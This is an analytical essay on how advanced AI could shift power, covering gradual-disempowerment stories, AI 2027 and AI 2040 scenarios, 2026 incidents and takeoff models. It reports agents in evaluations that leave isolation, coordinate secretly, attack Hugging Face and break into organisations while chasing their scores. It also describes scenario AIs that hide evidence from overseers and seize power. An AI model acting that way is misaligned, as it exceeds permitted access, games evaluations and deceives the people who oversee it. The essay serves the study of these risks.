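Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, tells a story about automated companies in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). It begins with software that helps managers make more profitable decisions. Soon the software manages staff directly, and firms that don't use it fall behind. Heavily automated firms in construction, materials and utilities start to trade mostly with one another, because they can make deals faster than firms run by people. Once they also have robot factories, they need nothing from anyone outside this "production web".

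The web's companies find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, so auditors lose the paper trail. Prices fall, which makes competition cases hard to win in courts that look for harm to consumers. Even the companies' own directors can't tell whether the firms serve people or merely keep them content. By the time the public agrees that the firms are dangerous, they supply people's basic needs and defend their factories well. Eventually the firms use up farmland, water and oxygen, which people need but machines don't.

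Critch tells the story several times with different details but the same ending. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate and regulators demand detailed reports, but some countries relax their rules to attract the new companies, and the others must follow or fall behind. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, where different people may take the lead and someone may briefly wander off, but the group still arrives. Restraining one company would achieve little if competition pushed another to take its place.

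In the fastest version, automated organisations build free houses around the world and give cars to homeowners who might object to falling property prices. Most people think humanity has been very lucky. Worried officials find it hard to organise against something so popular.

In 2024 Critch estimated a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI and die out as a result, with most of that risk falling between 2030 and 2040. This is a personal judgement, and the final step of his story is the least convincing. Companies that no longer need customers are still a long way from being able to use up the world's farmland while armies stand by. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity*, make the general point that each step in such a chain needs its own evidence. For example, showing that companies will automate doesn't show that people could never reverse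 it.

### Could owners and voters still steer?

All these accounts have to explain why the people who own the machines and elect the governments wouldn't change course. If AI systems honestly serve their users, a company director could ask hers where the company's strategy will lead in 20 years, and a president could ask which companies threaten the state. The United States, its allies and China produce most of the world's output, so only a few governments would have to agree on limits. These governments have regulated companies and invaded small countries over much less than their own survival, and they have so far avoided a nuclear war.

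Competition may also squeeze people out more slowly than Critch's story suggests. Suppose that wealth grows in proportion to the share of income its owners reinvest, and that the rest of the economy reinvests 99%. If a small group reinvests a share *s*, then by the time the rest of the economy has grown 10,000-fold, the group's size relative to it has changed by a factor of

10,000^(*s*/0.99 − 1)

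| Share the group reinvests | Its relative size, compared with the start | Growth in its own wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 69% | About 6,900-fold |
| 80% | 17% | About 1,700-fold |
| 50% | 1% | About 100-fold |

During an enormous economic expansion, a group that spends a twentieth of its income loses less than a third of its relative position, while one that spends half becomes a hundred times richer but almost irrelevant, a clear case of relative disempowerment. Very rich people could probably live well on a twentieth of their income, so the arithmetic supports the optimists, as long as the group earns the same returns as everyone else and keeps its property.

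Neither condition is certain. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's point that England's landed aristocracy started the Industrial Revolution with most of the wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Owning the old source of wealth did not guarantee a share in the new one. Owners who do invest in the new source would also speed up the process, because shares in the most automated companies would tend to be the most profitable.

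Honest AI advisers might not be enough either. Each could faithfully help its own employer keep up with competitors, while together they pushed people out. Governments would have to agree on limits even though no single step seemed serious enough to call a summit. Their willingness to do so depends on whether the threat is more like nuclear weapons or climate change. Leaders have been careful with nuclear weapons because a mistake could kill them within hours. They have been much slower to act on climate change, where the harm is gradual and falls mostly on other people. Critch's early stages look more like climate change, though his final stage resembles the nuclear case.

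The optimists' case is much weaker if the advisers are not honest. Christiano worries that developers will train AI advisers on their users' approval, which is easy to measure, and that reassuring advice will often get more approval than accurate advice. So much of this disagreement depends on the technical question of whether developers can train AI to tell people things they don't want to hear.

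Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, criticises theorists of gradual decline for including feedback that worsens the decline but leaving out feedback that slows it, such as protest, political conflict and refusal to use the technology. People act on what they expect, so a sound bank can fail if its customers believe it is about to and withdraw their money. Similarly, people who expect AI to make them powerless may rebel long before it could. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a social singularity.

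People are already resisting automation. American dockworkers have stopped it in their ports, and AI was a well-funded issue in the 2026 elections. But resistance may not restore people's influence. Dockworkers kept their jobs because ports still needed them, and the theory of gradual disempowerment predicts that such leverage will disappear. Resistance probably works best early, while a strike can still stop something important.

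### AI systems as holders of power

When people lose influence, AI systems may gain it. Christiano's 2019 essay describes how some could come to seek influence for its own sake. Training keeps whatever performs well, and an AI that seeks influence has reason to perform well while people are watching. If developers then give more responsibility to systems that seem trustworthy, they also reward skill at appearing trustworthy. Christiano was unsure how often this would happen, but thought it very plausible that developers would encounter such systems by default.

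At first, most of these systems would be useful and harmless, and society could catch the worst ones as long as the people or programs checking them knew more than the systems did. Later, so many institutions might rely on AI that society couldn't recover if the systems all failed at once, and a war or serious cyberattack could trigger such a failure. The failure could also be quieter. Generals might give an order, find that their automated forces ignore it, and be unable to respond without relying on the same machines.

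In an interview with AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined people delegating work to 100 billion AI employees. He argued that people would then have no other way to get the work done, and that the AI workforce would be strong enough to stop anyone who tried to dismantle it. If the AI workers were counted, nearly everyone doing anything in the world would oppose going back.

In Critch's production web, nobody has decisive power. No single system controls the others, and any company can lose to a competitor. Yet people can no longer change the outcome, so someone looking only for the most powerful actor would miss this case.

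### Why a shift may go unseen

Real decisions can shift to AI systems while officials keep their formal authority. A minister may still sign every regulation after AI systems have drafted it, compared the alternatives and explained what existing law allows. The constitution hasn't changed, and voters can still replace the minister, but her successor will consult the same systems. Tracking how often officials reject AI recommendations, and whether they could produce a workable alternative without AI, would reveal more than counting human approvals.

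Delegation alone does not prove that people have lost power. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that people remain in control if they keep effective decision rights, can replace the system, and have institutions that can revise the arrangement. For example, a driver who follows satellite navigation everywhere can still turn it off. People become permanently disempowered only when they have no realistic way back, which is much harder to observe than delegation.

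Because companies use their strongest systems internally first, a developer could also hand over much of its research to AI without outsiders noticing. Even its directors might not know how much of that research the staff still understood.

Economic statistics would probably give late warning. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo argues that an AI takeover could happen before growth accelerates. More capable AI would cause both faster growth and loss of control, and there is no reason to expect growth to come first. Factories take years to build, whereas a system that can influence officials or break into networks may need only a few months of access. He compares predicting AI from GDP to predicting fossil fuel use from the planet's temperature.

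In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Kokotajlo dates a takeover from the point of no return, which he defines as the day when people working to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. That day might come years before world output first doubles within a four-year period or anyone deploys a superhuman AI. A career plan or new regulator that needs ten years to become effective would be too late if the point of no return comes in five.

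A government could lose its independence from an AI supplier without noticing. Suppose its tax authority would need 18 months to replace the supplier, but the government can pay its bills for only six months without new revenue. The law still lets it cancel the contract, but in practice it can't leave unless the supplier agrees to keep working during the changeover. It lost its independence when the replacement time first exceeded six months, perhaps because of a routine software upgrade that nobody thought of as political.

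This argument could become impossible to disprove, because if the point of no return can pass unnoticed, someone can claim at any time that it already has. They can make the claim testable by naming something specific that people can no longer do, such as running the tax system without a particular supplier.

### Three incidents in 2026

Several incidents in 2026 give some limited evidence of how quickly people find out what AI systems have done. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. Anthropic's models broke into three real organisations during evaluations that the company had set up incorrectly. AI agents also gained access to a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

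| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the public or government learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July, with detailed reports on 26 August |
| Access to the Australian Medicare portal | June | August | September |
| Break-ins during Anthropic's evaluations | From April | By 30 July | 30 July |

The Hugging Face dates come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and Fortune's coverage of it, and the Anthropic dates from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

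In the Hugging Face case, the victim announced the attack four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. The evaluation organisation METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation would score them. This is a small example of Christiano's problem, since the agents pursued the measure instead of the purpose behind it.

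The longest known delay between an incident and its discovery by the developer was about two months, in the Medicare case. The Australian government and public found out roughly a month after that. In Anthropic's case, up to three and a half months passed between the earliest break-in and its disclosure. One of the models involved was internal, so outsiders could not have learned about its behaviour by testing Anthropic's products.

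None of these incidents shifted power permanently, and OpenAI was able to contain its agents. They are evidence only about visibility, and they probably overstate it, because the table can include only incidents that somebody discovered. A break-in is also easier to notice than a ministry gradually ceasing to understand its own decisions, because a break-in leaves traces in computer logs and has a victim who may complain.

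### Did the warnings change who decides?

People who find a gradual takeoff reassuring expect it to produce warnings. Weak systems would fail in limited ways, the public would become alarmed, and developers and governments would take more care before stronger systems arrived. On this view, a company that kept deploying dangerous AI after a series of worsening accidents would be as reckless as a state that used nuclear weapons in every small war. No nuclear power has used the weapons in war since 1945, despite many close calls.

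Christiano argued in a 2019 essay that if people are good at fixing small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one. The next failure could then be too large to recover from, and until it happens nobody can prove that expensive precautions are necessary.

The warnings of 2026 led to training pauses, promises of outside audits, questions from the European Commission and plans for an American incident-reporting system. Legislators can now ask better questions, which may lead to laws, but no public body gained the power to approve training runs or internal use of AI models.

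The clearest exception is the Fable 5 order, which followed a warning from Amazon's researchers and took the decision about access away from Anthropic for 18 days. A warning can therefore change who decides, at least temporarily, when an official already has a legal tool that seems to apply. The evidence behind the order was weaker than that from the Hugging Face attack, so the strength of a warning may matter less than whether anyone has the authority to act on it.

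New reporting rules will fix only part of the delay. New York's 72-hour deadline and the 48-hour deadline that House Democrats have requested both start when a developer discovers an incident. They could shorten the delay between August and September in the Medicare case, but not the delay between June and August. Shortening that earlier delay would require developers to monitor their own agents better, or outsiders to have access to the records.

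### Indicators of a power shift

Power may shift without a dramatic event, so it would help to measure the conditions that make a shift possible. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking labour's share of output, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes, how much AI systems spend without supervision, and AI's role in courts and policy. They also suggest tracking the complexity of legislation, but this is a weak indicator because laws can become more complicated for reasons unrelated to AI.

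Four indicators seem particularly useful for the question of who can overrule whom.

| Indicator | Worrying sign | Who measures it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of decisions delegated to AI | People approve almost everything and can't produce alternatives | Anthropic, for its own AI research |
| Gap between internal and public models | Developers rely on systems far ahead of anything outsiders can test | Developers, and government testers in part |
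| The state's dependence on citizens for revenue | Taxes on AI profits replace taxes on work | Tax and statistical offices, without a separate figure for AI |
| Ability to switch AI suppliers | Replacement takes longer than the institution can function without AI | Nobody regularly, it seems |

The most direct measure of delegation comes from Anthropic, which reported in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work. Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings, so the figure needs an independent check. There seems to be no comparable data over time for ministries, armies or banks, where delegation would matter more to most citizens.

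Public benchmarks can't measure the gap between internal and released models, and government testers see only what developers choose to submit. Developers could make a simple improvement by reporting the date they first used each model internally, along with its scores on a few standard tests. Outsiders could then compare those dates with the release dates to see whether the gap was growing.

Governments already publish how much they collect from wages, consumption and company profits, and statisticians calculate labour's share of output. These figures have no separate category for AI, which would be hard to define because a bank that replaces half its staff with software still reports its profits as banking profits. The current figures would probably give little warning anyway, because AI developers' revenues are still small compared with the whole economy and they pay little tax on profits.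 Tax dependence is therefore likely to change later than delegation.

It might be tempting to combine such indicators into one number. Sienicki and Sienicki write the gap between what AI can do and what people can control as

*G*(*t*) = *C*_AI(*t*) − *C*_control(*t*)

where *C*_AI stands for the consequential capabilities of AI systems at time *t*, and *C*_control for society's capacity to understand, restrain and interrupt them. They acknowledge that neither quantity has an agreed unit, so nobody can do the subtraction yet. A growing gap wouldn't prove that control had become inadequate either, because existing safeguards might still have a comfortable margin, and a constant gap could already be too large.

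The ability to switch suppliers is easier to test. The Pentagon did so without planning to when it blacklisted Anthropic, and three months later it was still testing substitutes. Other institutions could run a test before a dispute begins. Each year, a tax authority or hospital could run one department for a week without its main AI supplier and record which tasks stopped. If recovery took longer each year, the institution would have a warning that didn't depend on a developer's honesty or on growth statistics.

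## Who holds power in the published scenarios

Anyone who writes a detailed story about the future of AI has to choose who ends up in charge or explain why nobody does. The best-known story, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), follows a fictional company month by month and has two endings. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo runs, published a second scenario, *AI 2040*, as a recommendation rather than a prediction.

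Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* predicted a state-run project. RAND wrote scenarios about how advanced AI could change the balance of power between nations. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* has no timeline of events, but it belongs in the comparison because it describes a future in which no actor gains decisive power.

| Scenario | Speed of takeoff | Who leads | What makes the lead matter | Who takes the key decision | Who holds power at the end |
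|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Nine months from superhuman coding to superintelligence | One American company, two months ahead of China | AI systems that do AI research | Company leaders and officials on one committee, then the president | AI systems |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | Thirteen months | The same company, after it absorbs its rivals' computing | Five times as much computing as China | The same committee, then the president | 10 to 20 executives and officials, who may or may not give it up |
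| *AI 2040* | Superintelligence in 2040 instead of 2030 | Several companies in several countries | Very little, because they publish their research | The American and Chinese governments | Many actors, if the plan works |
| *Situational Awareness* | About a year once AI can do AI research | The United States | Military superiority | The US government | The US government and its allies |
| RAND's scenarios | Varies | One project, a few or many | How centralised development is | Varies | Varies |
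| *AI as Normal Technology* | Decades | Nobody for long | Very little, because adoption is slow | Many firms, agencies, courts and users | Roughly the institutions that hold it now |

The takeoff in *AI 2027* is only loosely gradual. Its final stage takes less than a year, although two years of visible progress come first and governments have time to get involved.

### From the company to the White House

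*AI 2027* calls its leading company OpenBrain, a made-up name used to avoid singling out a real firm. Its competitors are three to nine months behind. OpenBrain builds AI mainly to speed up its own research, and by September 2027 it has 300,000 copies of a model called Agent-4, which make about a year's worth of ordinary algorithmic progress every week. The Chinese company DeepCent is two months behind. At Agent-4's pace, that lead is worth nearly nine years of ordinary algorithmic progress.

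Government officials become involved early. In January 2027 OpenBrain withholds its newest model, Agent-2, from the public, and only company insiders, a few dozen officials and some Chinese spies know what it can do. In February the company shows the model to the National Security Council and the Pentagon. OpenBrain wants good relations with the executive branch because it is almost the only actor that could still stop the company.

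Then China steals Agent-2, and the White House adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team. By May, everyone who works on the company's models needs a security clearance. Some foreigners, people with suspect political views and employees who sympathise with AI safety lose their positions. Security bodies therefore influence who works at OpenBrain before they have much say over what it builds. The company also loses some of the people most likely to object to its later decisions.

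Everyone else acts too late. Rival American companies ask for regulation in July, but OpenBrain already has the president's support. Allied governments discover they have been seeing obsolete models. In October, after a whistleblower tells the New York Times that Agent-4 may be working against its makers, Congress issues subpoenas and holds hearings, but these have no decisive effect.

The decision goes to a new Oversight Committee, which the government creates by expanding its contract with OpenBrain. The text describes it as a joint management committee of company leaders and several government employees, and mentions no legislators, judges, foreign representatives or independent scientists. The committee casts ten votes, but the text doesn't specify how many belong to government officials, so it is unclear whether they could outvote the company. The White House considers replacing OpenBrain's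 chief executive but backs down when employees protest.

### Two votes of six to four

The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in the race ending and 6–4 to slow down and reassess in the slowdown ending, so two members changing their votes would be enough to turn one ending into the other.

In AI 2027, after the committee votes to keep using Agent-4, Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to it instead of to OpenBrain. The successor, Agent-5, is better at office politics than any group of people. It shows the committee reassuring evidence and hides anything alarming. China offers large concessions for a pause, but the president agrees with OpenBrain's leaders that he shouldn't stop while he is winning.

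In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, December 2027 is probably the last month in which people have any plausible chance of controlling their future. Officials keep their jobs but almost always accept the advice of Agent-5, an AI system. In 2029 the American and Chinese AI systems negotiate a peace treaty that serves their own goals, and in mid-2030 their joint successor kills nearly everyone. The point of no return therefore comes about two and a half years before anything people would recognise as a takeover.

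In the slowdown ending of "AI 2027", researchers catch Agent-4 lying, shut it down and build more transparent models. OpenBrain loses its lead in research. The president uses the Defense Production Act to close the AI projects of five American competitors and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%, compared with about 10% for China's DeepCent. Since AI systems now do the research in both countries, computing power matters more than talented staff, and OpenBrain slowly pulls ahead again.

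The merger also changes the committee, which now has five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the president. The full committee must approve changes to the AI's instructions, and members can all read each other's conversations with it. The president still makes the biggest choice himself, deciding after consulting the committee to try to defeat China instead of offering a compromise, though the two sides later sign a treaty.

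During the 2028 election, the committee gives both parties equal access to its AI because some members believe in fair elections and others fear that a colleague would expose them if they cheated. By 2030, a world government operates under the United Nations name, but the United States obviously controls it. The committee still commands the AI systems that could overrule everyone else, and Kokotajlo and colleagues say it might surrender that power to Congress or use it to end democracy.

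Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a 2026 interview with Kokotajlo, summarise the two endings as extinction and an irreversible concentration of power. "Irreversible" is stronger than the text of the second ending supports, because a few people hold decisive power in 2028 but the scenario leaves open whether they keep it.

The endings are also different kinds of forecast. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending by repeatedly asking what would happen next. For the slowdown ending, they started from an outcome they wanted, in which people stay in control, and looked for the most likely way to get there. They acknowledge that this ending makes optimistic assumptions about how easily researchers can give AI the right goals. Those assumptions affect who ends up with power at least as much as the committee's vote does, because even a careful committee would lose power if the new models were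 deceiving it.

### A deal between two governments

*AI 2040: Plan A* starts from a slower forecast, in which a race would produce superintelligence in 2030. In an August 2026 interview with Lawfare, Kokotajlo said the scenario simply assumes the government does what he and his co-authors recommend. Congress passes a modest transparency law in 2027. AI is the main issue in the 2028 presidential election, and the candidates argue over whether to race China or make a deal. The unnamed winner chooses a deal.

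In *A short summary of AI 2040*, the United States and China publicly declare their computing infrastructure and pause all new training. After long negotiations, training resumes under a joint system called Total Research Transparency, which requires frontier developers to publish their algorithms. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* (2026) that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights" (the trained parameters). Outsiders could then check what the companies were doing but couldn't simply download the finished systems.

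If every company published its ideas, the leader would lose much of the advantage described in Kokotajlo's own model of technological leads, where the leader pulls ahead by building on secret ideas. Companies would then differ mainly in how much computing they have and how well they use it. Power would move to whoever counts the chips and decides how they may be used. In Plan A, two governments hold that power and jointly control the pace of the transition. This avoids a single winner, but other countries have much less say.

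Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he ranks concentration of power second among the dangers of superintelligence, after loss of control and ahead of a world war. He considers the automation of AI research a power grab even if it goes perfectly, because a chief executive with an army of obedient superintelligences might be able to control the US government like a puppet. Plan A would stop a company from gaining that much power, but it explains less about what would stop the two governments from misusing their position.

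The economy would keep growing under the plan. A reader's comment under the announcement quotes a footnote in which world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s (the original wording contains an obvious slip). That is an average of about 70% a year, or a doubling every 16 months. Institutions would have ten extra years before superintelligence, but the economy would be changing faster during those years than ever before.

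Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A as fundamentally an arms control deal. Such a deal needs a way to settle disputes, and *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that Plan A lacks a good one. If either country thinks the other is being unsafe, it can destroy the other's most valuable AI investments, and the other can retaliate in kind. The critic sees few options between arguing and making that threat, and compares the arrangement to a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis. If the two countries share power without a good way to settle disagreements, the government more willing to risk disaster could gain the advantage.

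The two states might also be unable to carry out the plan. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that winning an election doesn't create the agency to run such a system. China is good at building infrastructure and directing firms, but much less suited to independent audits and honest disclosure of work linked to its military. The United States has stronger courts and more private expertise, but it can't direct companies and construction as quickly. Plan A needs each government to have both sets of strengths.

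Another commenter under the announcement asks why the US government doesn't take over the AI companies. If voters dislike the companies and both candidates are competing to sound tough, a takeover is an easy promise to understand. The commenter also doubts that a government would leave private companies in control of superintelligence if it thought the technology dangerous enough to justify a treaty with China. The omission is odd, since *AI 2027*, by the same writers, already included forced mergers.

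Kokotajlo told Lawfare that almost nothing important happens in the scenario until the deal with China. He now thinks serious domestic regulation would probably come first and make a deal easier. That would give Congress and American regulators a larger role than they have in the scenario.

### State projects and centralisation

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that the US government would have some form of project to build advanced AI by 2027 or 2028. He thought AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, and that hundreds of millions of copies might then compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. He found it hard to imagine the government leaving such a technology to a San Francisco start-up.

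In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner suggests that a national AI project might resemble the Pentagon's relationship with a large arms manufacturer, with developers and cloud companies joining more or less voluntarily. He doesn't expect soldiers to seize the laboratories. The president and the military chain of command would make the important decisions. He prefers this to control by a private chief executive because the American government has courts, elections and long experience of handling dangerous weapons.

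Aschenbrenner's answer, that a state project gains power, is one of the clearest, but it depends on two claims. The first is that superintelligence gives its owner a decisive military advantage, which nuclear deterrence may prevent. The second is that laws and voters can still restrain the government after it acquires AI that can replace many of its officials and soldiers. If the second claim is false, the state project is the institution that a few insiders would most like to capture.

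RAND's scenarios vary mainly in how centralised AI development is, from a few tightly controlled projects to many developers. This is useful because the same technology can strengthen a government if one project has it and weaken that government's control if many do.

Centralisation is partly a result of power as well as a cause of it. Governments merge companies when they are strong enough to overcome the companies' resistance. A scenario that starts with a centralised project skips the struggle to create it, where much of the dispute between companies and states would take place. *AI 2027* is stronger on this point because it shows each stage of the government's growing influence.

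### A future in which nobody becomes decisive

If AI spreads as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect in "AI as Normal Technology", no single actor's decisions matter much. Hospitals decide whether to trust an AI diagnosis, insurers decide what to cover, and courts decide who pays when something goes wrong. A six-month lead gives a laboratory only a temporary commercial advantage.

On this account, the greatest danger for the distribution of power is that governments overreact to their fear of superintelligence. If they restrict it to a few licensed firms, they may create the concentration of power they wanted to prevent. This argument is close to an objection to Plan A, although Plan A also tries to keep several companies in business.

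Slow adoption doesn't guarantee that power stays widely spread, because gradual disempowerment could happen through ordinary decisions to adopt AI. Narayanan and Kapoor assume that hospitals, insurers and courts will remain able to reverse these decisions. Their scenario depends on this assumption as much as *AI 2027* depends on rapid AI research.

### Answers built into the stories

*AI 2027* depends on one company having a clear lead. Inventing that company made the story easier to follow, but it also lets a single committee decide the outcome by supervising one firm. If two American companies were only weeks apart, a vote to stop one company's model would give the other the lead, so the committee would have to control both from the start. Kokotajlo and colleagues solve this problem only in the slowdown ending, where the president shuts down the competitors.

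Courts play almost no part in the merger. Kokotajlo and colleagues admit in a footnote that it works because the companies' leaders cooperate. The leaders don't sue, they accept token payments for their computing power, and in return they get places in the new organisation. This is possible, but it is a generous assumption about people giving up some of the most valuable companies in the world.

Anthropic's lawsuits against the Pentagon suggest that some companies would resist. But the main rulings took about six months, and in *AI 2027* superintelligence arrives within six months of the committee's vote in either ending. Courts might have little effect in such a fast takeoff, even if judges wanted to intervene, unless they suspended the merger while considering it.

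Government agencies are also unusually united in these stories. Aschenbrenner writes about the US government as one actor with one aim, and every department in *AI 2027* does what the president wants. Recently, however, the NSA used Anthropic's Mythos while the Pentagon was blacklisting the company. Divided agencies could slow a state project or allow a company to play one off against another.

Plan A assumes who will hold power most openly, because it is a recommendation. A recommendation should be judged by whether it would work if people followed it, and Friedman objects that governments couldn't follow Plan A even if they wanted to. Narayanan and Kapoor's assumption is the hardest to notice, because they in effect assume that institutions will keep behaving as they do now.

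### What a detailed story can show

Kokotajlo recommends "scenario scrutiny," in which someone with a plan writes down, year by year, who would carry it out and how others would respond. He told Lawfare that many plans turn out not to work when written out this way, or at least to have problems their supporters hadn't seen. For example, someone turning a general proposal for the government to supervise AI into a scenario has to specify who votes, which the proposal can leave out, and readers can then notice that nobody on the supervising committee answers to Congress.

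A good scenario can show that a sequence of events is coherent. If nobody can find a step that requires the people involved to act against their interests or beyond their abilities, the outcome is possible. This scrutiny also helped improve *AI 2027*, which drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

A detailed scenario can't show that its outcome is likely. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, says that adding detail to a claim makes it more useful to argue about but less likely to be true. If a scenario needs ten things to happen and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the whole scenario has a chance of about 11%. Readers easily miss this because each added detail makes the story more vivid.

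A scenario's ending can be much more likely than the sequence of events it describes, because other sequences may lead to the same outcome. People lose control in both Critch's production web and the race ending of *AI 2027*, though the two scenarios have little else in common. Showing that one sequence is improbable therefore does not refute the general warning about losing control.

The opposite mistake is also possible, because choosing the most likely continuation at each moment, as Kokotajlo says he and his co-authors did, doesn't necessarily lead to the most probable result. Suppose the most likely next step has a 40% chance and leads to an AI takeover, while two other steps have a 30% chance each and both leave people in charge. A writer who always follows the most likely step will write about the takeover, even though people stay in charge 60% of the time.

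CFG's *The future of AI* offers five scenarios, ranging from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion, and suggests that policymakers test each policy against all of them. This identifies measures that would help in most of the scenarios, but it doesn't show how probable any scenario is. Judging that requires comparing the predictions with events.

### Pace and politics in 2026

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measured progress in 2025 moved at roughly 65% of the predicted speed. It calculated a speed for each numerical prediction and then averaged by category, because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing and would otherwise have dominated the result. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives 75%.

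Progress was slower than the scenario predicted on some measures and faster on others. The scenario predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%, less than a fifth of the expected gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. In a later reply, the graders at Second Thoughts say revenue has since moved further ahead of the scenario. The scenario had the leading company reaching $55 billion a year in 2026, and Anthropic had passed that rate by the third quarter.

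These grades measure pace and provide little evidence about institutions, because the 2025 chapters contain hardly any politics. The main exception is the gap between American companies, which the graders put at zero to two months instead of the predicted three to nine. A reader who commented on the grading doubted that any company was in the lead, since different companies were ahead in different areas. For the question of power, overestimating the lead is a more serious error than overestimating progress on a coding benchmark, because the plot depends on one company being ahead.

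The political predictions for 2026 and 2027 have to be checked separately. The 2027 predictions aren't due yet, but some of the events they predict have already happened or begun to look less likely.

| Prediction in *AI 2027* | Date in the story | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China starts to merge its AI developers into one national effort | Mid-2026 | Several developers still release their own open-weight models |
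| The Pentagon quietly expands its contracts with the leading developer, slowed by bureaucracy | Late 2026 | Slow vetting, contracts with several developers and a public fight with one of them |
| A developer withholds its best model and briefs officials | January and February 2027 | Anthropic did both with Mythos in 2026 |
| Congress turns on the developers, led by the opposition party | October 2027 | Democrats won both houses and promised subpoenas |
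| Company leaders and officials jointly supervise the leading developer | October 2027 | No joint body, and a Super Intelligence Force made up of officials |
| Companies accept a forced merger under the Defense Production Act | November 2027, slowdown ending | The Pentagon threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, which refused its terms |

AI 2027, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, was most accurate about the early contacts between developers and security officials. It predicted that governments would first take an interest in AI's hacking ability, and that a company would want to tell the executive branch about a dangerous model before releasing it. Both happened almost a year earlier than in the scenario, although technical progress was slower than predicted. Institutions can evidently respond to less capable AI than a forecaster expects.

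The evidence on China is weaker. Rival open-weight releases from Chinese companies don't look like a national merger, but the companies could share research quietly while still selling separate products. The story also had DeepCent about six months behind in mid-2026, close to the eight months that US government testers estimated for DeepSeek's model that April.

AI 2027 depicts cooperation between the US government and the leading AI company, OpenBrain. Officials gain influence by adding conditions to a contract, and OpenBrain accepts them to keep the president's support. In 2026, there was mostly conflict instead. When Anthropic refused the government's terms, the government excluded the company, which is almost the opposite of absorbing it. This is also evidence against Aschenbrenner's prediction that AI labs will merge with the government more or less voluntarily, though his deadline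 has not passed and a frightening incident could still change both sides' minds.

Kokotajlo told Lawfare that 1,000 employees of AI companies had signed a petition saying that governments should be able to slow AI development and coordinate this internationally, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had broadly endorsed it. This is one encouraging sign for Plan A, but it is limited evidence that the companies would accept an order to stop, which is much harder than supporting a power for governments.

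If a scenario runs later than predicted, different officials may be in office when its key decisions are made, because election dates are fixed. *AI 2027* places its committee's vote in October 2027, about 30 months after publication. If technical progress ran at 65% of the predicted speed, the vote would come after about 46 months, in early 2029, just after a new president and Congress had taken office. Different people would probably hold the government's seats on the committee, and two changed votes are enough to produce the scenario's other ending.

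## What takeoff models and expert surveys say about power

Scenario writers choose how fast AI improves, whereas takeoff models calculate it from assumptions about research. Anyone can change those assumptions and see how the result changes. Most of these models contain only one actor, so they are much more informative about how long a takeoff might last than about who would gain power from it.

### The equation behind the models

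Most quantitative takeoff models start from an equation that economists use for technological progress:

growth rate of *A* = *c* *R*^*λ* *A*^(−*β*)

Here *A* is the software level, meaning how much useful AI work a developer gets from a given amount of computing. Its growth rate is its yearly percentage increase. *R* is research effort, whether from people or AI systems. The exponent *λ* measures how much extra effort raises the growth rate. If *λ* is 0.5, four times the effort doubles the growth rate, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent *β* measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find as software improves, and the constant *c* sets the units.

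While people do all the research, *R* grows only as fast as developers can hire. If AI does the research, better software amounts to more researchers, so *R* rises with *A*. Replacing *R* with *A* turns the right-hand side into *cA*^(*λ*−*β*). Growth then accelerates only if *λ* is larger than *β*, meaning *λ*/*β* exceeds 1. If the ratio is below 1, each improvement still speeds up research, but not enough to offset the next one being harder.

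The table assumes that AI does all the research, computing stays constant and the first doubling of *A* takes a year.

| *λ* | *β* | *λ*/*β* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.71 | 3.3 years |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 10 years |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.41 | 75 years |

In the first row, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than three and a half years, so some physical limit must stop the process.

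### How the models differ

Davidson's 2023 model focuses on the period when AI does some, but not all, of the research on software and chips. It splits this research into many tasks, and AI takes over more of them as effective computing (the computing used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software) rises. Each automated task speeds up research, so the next task can be automated sooner. Because of this feedback, Davidson expected only about three years between AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them.

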